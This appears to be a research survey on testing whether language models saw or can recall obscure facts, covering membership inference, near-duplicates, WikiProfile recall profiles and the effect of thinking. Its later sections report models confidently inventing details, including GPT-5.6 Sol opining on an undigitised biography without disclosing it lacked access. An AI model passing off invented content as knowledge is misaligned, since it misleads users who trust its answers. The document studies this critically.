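Nik Khah used his counts of sentences from novels to check whether more copies make a text easier to detect. In one test, he compared 162 of these sentences with 115 that infini-gram could not find in the corpus. He had made most of the 115 by changing one word of a real sentence. The plain loss on the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.60.

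There is no sign that loss becomes a better indicator of a sentence's presence as the number of copies rises from one to nearly 1,000. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the apparent decline may be due to chance.

The loss was more informative for famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, with an AUC of 0.83. These lines had a median of about 1,200 copies. However, the test compared only 12 of them with ten altered versions, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98. Famous lines are also common in both corpora that Nik Khah searched, so he could not separate the effect of copy count from other features that make a line famous.

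For ordinary sentences, he could compare two models on the same words. For each of the 747 sentences with counts in both corpora, he calculated the difference in loss between an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, then checked whether the loss tended to be lower in the model whose corpus contained more copies. Comparing sentences only within the same novel, he found a correlation of −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. The number of copies explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. For models with 12 and 13 billion weights, the correlation was −0.07, which could plausibly be due to chance.

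This result is compatible with the twin experiment, where eight exposures made most papers detectable. Banaei and colleagues had an almost identical reference model and scored whole papers, thousands of tokens long. Nik Khah scored only short sentences, and his paired models differed in their corpora and in how they split text into tokens. A text can therefore leave a trace in a model that can't be detected from the loss on a single sentence. Nik Khah also tested only English literary prose, and he ran the largest models at reduced precision, which could have hidden part of the effect.

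He also found a problem with the common method of making comparison texts by changing one word. The original sentence had a lower loss than the changed version in at least 92 per cent of pairs. The typical gap was about 0.4, and it did not clearly grow with the number of copies below 1,000. The loss seems to have been lower because the author's original word fitted better, not because the models had memorised the sentence. If a researcher changed "baker" to "grocer" in the report about Hale and the original had a lower loss, the reason might only be that "baker" suits the rest of the sentence better.

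### Near-copies

Membership tests usually ask whether one exact text was in the corpus, but newspapers have long copied each other's articles. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested how such copying affects the results. They chose 200 modern news articles published in several slightly different versions. They then further trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights many times, using different combinations of articles.

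The test's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of articles when neither the article nor any near-copy was in the training data. When a near-copy was present but the article itself was not, the test wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent. After near-copies above a certain similarity were removed and the model was retrained, the less similar versions that remained still caused false alarms in more than 90 per cent of cases. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original had much less effect.

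This is a serious problem for a publisher trying to prove that a developer used the publisher's own version of an article. It matters less for Hale, because the model could have learned his name from any of the four reports. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind can support the claim that a model trained on some version of a text. However, a model trained only on a reprint that omits Hale's name could still have a suspiciously low loss on the full report.

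Near-copies of a text also add to a model's memorization of it, which helps when OCR has garbled each copy differently. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token passages into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies of a passage and 0.59 with a single copy. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced in each, it was 0.68. Their later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), reports that an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

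If words average five letters and errors are independent, an OCR character error rate of 1 per cent would put a mistake in about 5 words in 100. At that rate, four reprints might leave nearly as strong a trace as four exact copies. At 5 per cent, about 23 words in 100 would be wrong, and the reprints would lose much of their benefit. This comparison is rough, partly because OCR errors, unlike the replacements in this experiment, can break one word into several tokens.

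### Completing text that was not in the corpus

Another test is to give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it can continue the text word for word. This works even without access to the model's probabilities, and a long, exact continuation seems hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that a model's ability to complete a text word for word doesn't always prove that the text was in its training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found 151,598 passages for which it could produce the next 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. In their experiments, models trained after such deletions could still complete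 up to about 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

This was mostly because near-copies were still in the data. When the researchers also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1 per cent. Many of the remaining passages followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an OLMo 2 model and found that much of the text the model could complete was boilerplate, such as software licences.

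In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained existing models on damaged versions of a new text, with many tokens replaced at random or letters switched between upper and lower case. Some models could then produce the undamaged text, which none of the versions contained. A model might similarly reconstruct a clean sentence about Hale from several bad OCR copies. However, the researchers used up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, far more than there were reprints of his story.

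A researcher using this test should therefore ignore stock phrases. Victorian sports reporters often wrote that a man finished "amid loud cheers", and a model could produce those words for a race it had never read about. If the model continued "Thomas Hale, a baker, walked" with "forty miles backwards", that would be strong evidence that some version of the story was in the training data, because nothing in the opening suggests the rest.

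### Training a model to reconstruct a text

The tests described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model further to bring out traces of its training data that ordinary questions may miss.

The researchers divide each candidate text into an opening and an ending. They give the model the opening, and it generates several possible endings. A program compares these with the true ending and with endings from other candidate texts, and rewards the model according to the closest match. After many rounds, the researchers have the model generate new endings and measure how closely these resemble the true one. If the text was in the model's original training data, the model should need less of this additional training to reconstruct it.

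The method did better than the older tests in several comparisons. On excerpts from books, its AUC was 0.784, compared with 0.736 for the best older method, which just samples possible endings, and 0.606 for the plain loss. On arXiv papers, with an OLMo 3 model, its AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.815 for sampling. But the books and papers outside the training data were newer than those in it, so some of this success could come from differences in date. On a harder set that compares older and newer versions of Wikipedia articles, the method's AUC was only 0.606.

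Yin and colleagues avoided the date problem by dividing mathematics problems into groups at random and training a model on one group. Their method got an AUC of 0.705. The ordinary comparison with a reference model got 0.703, so the main advantage of their method in this test was that it didn't need a reference model. They did not report how many texts it could identify at a low false-positive rate, a figure needed for testing a single newspaper report.

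A researcher could try this on Hale if they had the model's weights and a group of similar reports from outside the corpus. The reward depends partly on the true ending, so the training could teach the model the answer, and even a model that had never read about Hale might improve. Greater improvement on his report than on the others would be evidence that the model had been trained on it.

### Applying the tests to old newspapers

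A researcher should use the version of the report that the developer is most likely to have had. If the model read a version with OCR errors, such as "Thomas Hule, a baker, walkcd forty miles", a clean transcription may miss some of the effect. Banaei and colleagues studied models that had read text from the source files of scientific papers. The effect measured on text extracted from the PDFs was about 35 per cent as large as on the source text, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 53 per cent. Newspapers could behave differently, but old and new OCR versions of a page can differ at least as much as those two kinds of text. The researcher should test each version that was available before the developer finished collecting data.

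The comparison reports should have similar OCR errors as well as similar dates and subjects, or the test may just separate clean text from damaged text. In the experiment with the scientific papers, the twin distinguished the two file types with an AUC of 0.84, although it had not been trained on any of the inserted documents.

A short report also gives the test less evidence, and Hale's might have 300 tokens. When Banaei and colleagues used only the first 16 tokens of long arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587. It rose to 0.726 with the first 4,096 tokens, and including the rest of the paper barely changed it.

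Most of these tests are impossible with a closed model that returns only text. Without token probabilities, the researcher can't calculate Min-K% or the loss, so they can't subtract a reference model's loss either. The reconstruction method also requires permission to train the model. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, offer a partial substitute. For each word in the text, they give the model the words before it, ask many times for the next word, and check how often the answers match or resemble the real one. They do this with and without some unrelated text in front.

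On ordinary web text from the Pile, this method had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.57, about the same as tests that used probabilities. Yi and Li also built a benchmark for recent commercial models, but it compares Wikipedia material from 2015 and 2016 with material from 2025, so a test could succeed by distinguishing older text from newer text. With 100 samples per word, a 237-word item like the one about the bricklayers' labourers would need more than 23,000 samples, and as many again with the unrelated text in front. Even then, if the model gave a surname a probability of one in a thousand, the surname would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 samples, so the method could easily miss a small increase in the probability of "Hale".

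A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that the report was absent. Even with a nearly perfect reference model, the test at a 1 per cent false-positive rate missed about 96 per cent of the documents that the model had been trained on once. Somebody testing a commercial model would normally have a much worse reference model or none. The report may also have come early in training, so that later text erased most of its effect, or the training data may have contained an OCR version that the researcher has never seen.

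## Telling a missing fact from one that cannot be recalled

A researcher has to ask about the walk in more than one way to find out whether a model learned Hale's name, and not just whether it was trained on the report. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, asked ten questions about each fact. Some helped the model by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared in training, and the others did not.

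### How the scoring works

In this method, a fact is a statement that links two things, such as a band and its bassist. The one mentioned first in the source text is the subject, and the other is the object. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

The researchers collected eight answers to each question, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked them. The grade for a question *q* is

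*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way, so five correct answers, two wrong ones and a refusal give a grade of 5/7, or 0.71.

Each fact *f* has a set of encoding tasks, *E*<sub>*f*</sub>, and a set of ordinary questions, *Q*<sub>*f*</sub>. The two definitions are:

- The model encodes *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*<sub>*f*</sub>.
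- The model knows *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*<sub>*f*</sub>.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the second standard stricter. They argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that it is stored, but a model that knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded.

This choice creates part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. There are two encoding tasks and four ordinary questions. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six, it would encode 99 per cent of facts, by passing at least one encoding task, but know only 66 per cent, by passing all four questions, even though the questions were no harder. Results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the separate figures for direct and reverse questions are still worth checking.

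### One fact, ten questions

One of the facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending with a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
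| Direct question (two wordings) | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question (two wordings) | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct and reverse question, with four possible answers | As above |

The first two tasks test encoding. The passage is typically about 100 words long and does not contain the answer. The question in context is included because a chat model may continue the article in another plausible way without giving the name.

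The direct and reverse questions test knowledge. Each has two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. The multiple-choice versions test recognition, with plausible wrong options. For the bassist, these include the band's guitarist and drummer.

Many recent models can write intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off for the encoding tasks so a model couldn't work out an answer it had not stored. They asked the other questions both with and without thinking.

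The results place each fact in one of five profiles. If a model completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson", the profile depends on the four ordinary questions. It is direct recall if the model passes all four without thinking, recall with thinking if it passes them all only with thinking, and recall failure if it still fails at least one with thinking. If the model fails both encoding tasks and the ordinary questions, the profile is encoding failure. Occasionally a model fails the encoding tasks but passes the ordinary questions with thinking, perhaps by working out the answer from other facts, and this profile is called inference without encoding.

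### What the models had stored

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. An automated process based on Gemini 2.5 Pro selected them from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, looking for facts that were hard to guess and unlikely to change. It used Google Search to check whether each question had only one possible answer, and dropped a fact if any of its questions had more than one. The researchers then tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, collecting about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models with published weights.

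| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

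GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent. Without thinking, though, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent of all the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 26 per cent. With thinking, those failure rates fell to 12 and 11 per cent. GPT-5 had encoded about three-quarters of the facts it couldn't produce even with thinking. GPT-5.2, a later model, did worse than GPT-5 on both encoding and recall.

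In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily have better access to them. However, size seems to have helped with recall too. The largest model directly recalled 47 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6 per cent for the smallest. It had also encoded over five times as many facts, so it had many more that it could fail to recall.

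The main findings depend little on how the researchers scored the answers. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the threshold was 0.99 instead of 0.5. GPT-5's marks matched Gemini's on 98.2 per cent of a sample of 4,160 answers.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

The results for obscure facts are the most relevant to Hale. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. But of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

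This suggests that the models Kandpal and colleagues tested, which scored low on rare facts, may have stored some of the facts they got wrong. Those models were much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, however, and in the smaller Gemma models obscurity greatly reduced encoding as well as recall.

Reversing a question also made recall harder. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions 82.9 per cent of the time and both reverse questions 74 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse versions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had linked the two parts of each fact in both directions, and that the difficulty was in producing the answer.

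Multiple choice can't quite establish that a model can recall a fact without help, because the options give it another way to find the answer. When asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, with "Love and Money" among the options, a model can use the link from the band to its bassist, which is the direction Wikipedia gives. It may have no usable link from the bassist to the band.

A model that can't answer "Who walked 40 miles backwards?" may do better with "What did Thomas Hale, a baker, do in 1887?" Changing only the wording is less likely to help. Researchers found no significant differences in 104 comparisons between formal and casual versions of a question, although they tried only two wordings of each.

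### Recognising an answer before being able to give it

A model may recognise Hale's name even if it can't produce it. Davidson and colleagues also studied how models first learn facts. They trained eight models, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models trained repeatedly on ten different wordings of each fact. They consistently learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. For a while, some judged answers well above chance but could almost never produce them.

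They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Share prices receive the most coverage and lottery numbers the least. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the right one 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. With lottery numbers, there was no year for which the models became reliable at both tasks. Hale's walk, which received four small reports, is probably more like the lottery numbers than the share prices.

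Recognition questions can therefore detect facts that ordinary questions miss, but they are easier to pass by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting more than half of eight answers right. But a model that has never read about Hale may choose the same name every time, perhaps because it sounds Victorian. That name has a one in four chance of being right, and repeating the question doesn't reduce that chance.

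Models also accept some wrong answers that are close to right ones. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed both the old and the new. Commercial models tested on the American singles chart were less likely to reject a song that had held a given position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Similarly, a model might say yes when asked whether John Townsend walked 40 miles backwards in 1887, because he was a backward walker. Its "yes" to Thomas Hale is therefore weak evidence unless it also rejects other backward walkers such as Townsend.

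### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, such as a bassist's name, even though recall doesn't obviously require step-by-step work as a mathematics problem does. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts it had not encoded.

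It also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

With thinking, the models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently. This would not happen if thinking only made the eight answers more varied, raising the chance that at least one was right. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step, became less consistent.

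Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Thinking to Recall*. They used two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, which can all answer with thinking on or off. They took questions from two sets of 1,000, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on the others, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

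One possible cause is extra computation. A model does more computation with every token it produces, so a long stretch of thinking gives it more processing before the answer, regardless of what the text contains. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode.

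One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. It gave the right year, 2018, both after its own thinking, which contained no useful facts, and after the repeated filler.

On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too. The model's thinking often listed facts related to the question, which could make the answer easier to recall, an effect known as priming.

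To separate priming from extra computation, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with this list than with meaningless text of about the same length. On EntityQuestions, giving the model the list with thinking switched on worked as well as the full thinking and used far less text.

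For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. It correctly named Birendra when given the names of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length.

Priming might help less with Hale. A model can recall many facts about Nepal's kings, but everything it could know about Hale may come from the same short report as the fact it can't recall. It might list other backward walkers, which could lead it to Townsend. Recalling related facts also hurts accuracy if those facts are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that 26.4 per cent of final answers on SimpleQA-Verified were correct when the thinking contained at least one false statement, compared with 41.4 per cent when all the stated facts were true. Part of the difference arose because hard questions produce more false statements and more wrong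 answers, but a smaller difference remained between responses to the same question.

Davidson and colleagues found, however, that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models did not meaningfully change how often they produced the right share price, score or lottery number. This may be because an isolated number has few related facts that could help a model recall it.

### How later training changes recall

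Developers can train a model to recall more of what it has stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first showed room for improvement by adding "think step-by-step" to trivia questions. This raised the scores of four reasoning models by an average of 0.8 points, although these models already think before answering. The same words did not generally help with mathematics.

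They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection. Its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. The model's reasoning became only slightly longer, and it often reached the right answer sooner.

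On SimpleQA, a much harder benchmark, the score rose only from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, which could be chance. A model of this size may never have stored most of those facts, and rewarding correct answers can't make it recall what it never stored. The result does not show how much a larger model would gain on obscure facts it had stored.

Training a model for another purpose can make its recall look much worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, which required an exact match with an accepted answer, fell from 65 to 44 per cent, although its scores on most multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

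The researchers looked at 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the retrained model had failed. In 77 per cent of these cases, the retrained model's answer was too long or in the wrong format, but not clearly wrong. When they put four example questions and answers before each question, the model gave an accepted answer in 90 per cent of the cases. A model could fail this kind of test by writing a paragraph about Hale's walk with his name in the middle, so a researcher should read the answers before deciding that the model lacks the fact.

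### Facts from neglected web pages

WikiProfile's facts come from pages that developers value. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead used web pages that a widely used quality filter would discard. They found pages that disagreed about the same fact and built a test, ElephantBench, from the disagreements. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The test has 1,094 questions, and the model is instructed to give every version it recalls.

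A response counts as complete if it gives all the versions, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or adds a wrong answer. The researchers tested 32 models, including several from the summer of 2026.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
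| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion weights | 15.0% | 60.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

We can learn very little about Hale from the best models' failure rate of 2 to 3 per cent on the neglected pages. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could find independent, authoritative support for each answer, such as a Wikipedia article. A feat reported only in newspapers could never pass that check. Many of the subjects are also famous, including Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass, and some answers are easy to guess, such as whether the Little Ice Age was global or regional.

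The less common versions are a better guide to what happens to thinly reported facts. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a public web corpus that supported each version. Complete answers were about 15 percentage points more common when support for the rarer version was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale. This is only a correlation, and the models' own training data may have differed from that corpus. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave every version. One of these questions was how many votes a New Zealand marriage bill received at its first reading, for which some pages give 78 and others 80.

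Old newspapers disagree in the same way. If three reported that Hale walked 40 miles and a fourth reported 46, a model that learned anything about the distance would probably give 40. A researcher who had found only the fourth newspaper might mark a correct recollection as wrong.

Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but it slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One small model gave both reported dates for Monroe's death when thinking was off, but with thinking on it gave only one and denied that reputable sources disagreed.

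### What carries over to newspaper-only feats

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia because they wanted facts that even small models were likely to have encoded. Developers often include Wikipedia more than once in a training corpus, and other websites copy it, so even its least-visited pages probably appear in training data more often than an item in a provincial weekly newspaper. The finding that frontier models encode 95 to 98 per cent of facts applies to facts that were almost certainly in their training data, probably several times.

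For Hale, we would also need to know how likely the report was to be in the corpus and how likely the model was to learn from so few copies. If those chances were 30 and 20 per cent, the chance that the model had encoded his walk would be 6 per cent. These figures are made up, but an answer that far from 95 per cent would not contradict anything in the study.

The recall results are more useful, because they show how little a failed question proves. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that a model has encoded an obscure fact, and that its recall is as good as Gemini 3 Pro's for facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages. If it fails the ordinary questions without thinking, the chance falls only to

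0.5 × 0.367 / (0.5 × 0.367 + 0.5) ≈ 27 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 36.7 per cent of the obscure facts it had encoded when it answered directly, and 16.6 per cent when it used thinking. At the second rate, a failure would lower the chance that a fact is encoded to 14 per cent. Recall would probably be worse for a feat reported only in newspapers than for a Wikipedia fact, so a failure to name Hale should lower that chance less.

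The figures may also differ for newer models. The latest models in the study are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary adds no others. ElephantBench covers later models but doesn't separate encoding from recall.

A successful completion can also mislead if the context makes the answer easy to guess. WikiProfile's selection process was meant to exclude such cases, but a real newspaper report has not been screened. Given a report that Hale had backed himself to finish in 12 hours and did so "with ten minutes to spare", a model can work out his time without having stored it.

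In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer as a hint, much as Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students category names. On English questions with answers longer than one token, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. But it raised a similar problem, because the token also narrows the possible answers and a model could use it to make a better guess.

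They therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had given about the same probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised the start of the right answer. This kind of hint would need care with Hale, because "Thomas" fits a great many Victorians and "Hale" gives away the surname that the test is supposed to find.

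A failed completion doesn't prove that nothing is stored, either. If a model named Thomas Hale in three of eight answers and someone else in the other five, its grade would be 0.375, and the fact would count as not encoded. Yet the three correct answers would be very strong evidence that his name was in the weights, provided the context did not suggest it. The threshold works for comparing models across thousands of facts, but it discards evidence about a single fact.

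Refusals cause the opposite problem, because one correct answer and seven refusals would give a grade of 1, while eight refusals would give no grade. This hardly matters in WikiProfile, where under 5 per cent of answers were refusals, partly correct or otherwise impossible to grade. But a model may well decline most questions about an unknown baker.

The passage in the test may also differ from the one in the training data, especially if OCR changed it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding tasks could have missed some stored facts, which might explain a few cases where thinking recovered a fact that seemed not to be encoded. Other researchers have found correct answers by examining a model's internal states or collecting a very large number of responses, even when the model's usual answer was wrong.

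## What a model's answers and internal states reveal about what it does not know

Whether a model says "I don't know" or confidently invents an answer depends heavily on how its developer trained it to behave when it is unsure, so neither response proves that the correct answer is missing from its weights. Researchers with access to the weights can also examine what happens inside the model before it answers.

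### The Doctor Fry test

In August 2026, a tester described questioning AI models about *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School who later became Dean of Lincoln. Only 2,000 copies were printed. The tester had bought one second-hand and could find no sign that anyone had digitised the book. The models answered ordinary questions about Fry well, using scattered information online, so the tester asked about the book itself. In the main prompt, the tester wrote as a user who had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham, and asked what the model thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

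OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar answers at every reasoning setting, from "Light" to "Extra High". At the highest setting, it called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous", cited a school register that lists Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870, and attributed the exaggeration to the biographer's admiration for his subject. According to the tester, almost nothing in the answer matched the book, and none of the models disclosed that they had no access to it. The tester then repeated the prompt, asking for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims. Only the answer at the "Low" setting acknowledged the problem. The others mostly added words like "tentative".

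The test was small and relied mainly on one prompt, which invited the model to play along. Search was switched on, so the answers don't separate what the model had learned in training from what it looked up. The tester also withheld what the book says about Fry's cricket, to reuse the question on future models. Readers therefore can't check the marking without finding a copy.

The test also can't show that the book was missing from the training data. A developer could have scanned it privately. The tester also inferred that the models lacked the text partly because they couldn't answer questions about it, which is circular if we want to know what a failed answer proves. The test does show that a detailed opinion about a text is no evidence that the model has read it.

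### Walking across the English Channel

Language models were confidently making up answers long before GPT-5.6 Sol. In a 2022 essay in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 gave no sign that it had no basis for them.

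A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, argued that the questions had led GPT-3 to invent answers. When the prompt told it to respond to nonsense with "yo be real", it often did. But one reader found that GPT-3 gave the same response to sensible questions with obscure answers, such as who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. When the reader added "don't know" as a separate option, GPT-3 gave that answer to the Harding question, but in a later attempt it answered "yo be real" again. The model's weights were the same each time, so the changes in its answers show nothing about what the weights contained.

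Another reader asked GPT-3 several times for the names of Harding's great-grandparents and got "Amos and Abigail Harding", "Amos and Arvilla Harding" and other combinations. Amos Harding was a real ancestor, but one generation too far back. The reader suggested that GPT-3 had stored enough to produce "Amos" and then filled in old-fashioned names to go with it. A wrong answer can therefore contain part of a stored fact. If a model gave Thomas Hall, Thomas Hayes and Thomas Hargreaves as the man who walked backwards in 1887, the repeated "Thomas" would be worth checking, although the name was common.

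The Channel question also had a better answer than Hofstadter expected. A reader pointed out that an asylum seeker had crossed on foot through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. Anyone who uses supposedly impossible feats to test whether a model makes up answers should first check that nobody has done them.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

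Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn spelling during pretraining because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements about such facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

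The model may still correctly recall facts it saw only once. The proof uses a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once in a large body of text, there must be many others that the text doesn't contain, and the number of one-off birthdays indicates how many. A model that perfectly remembered every birthday in its corpus would still have to guess the missing ones. Old newspapers contain many facts that appear only once, so a corpus with a few million newspaper pages probably lacks many similar facts from other pages. We can't determine from this result whether Hale's walk is in the corpus or missing from it.

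The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach them to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

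*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is better than declining only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the guess needs a better than 50 per cent chance of being right, and with penalties of three and nine points it needs 75 and 90 per cent. A model that gave "John Townsend" a 5 per cent chance of being the right answer should therefore name him on an ordinary test and decline on any test with these penalties. Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so tests without penalties favour the version that guesses.

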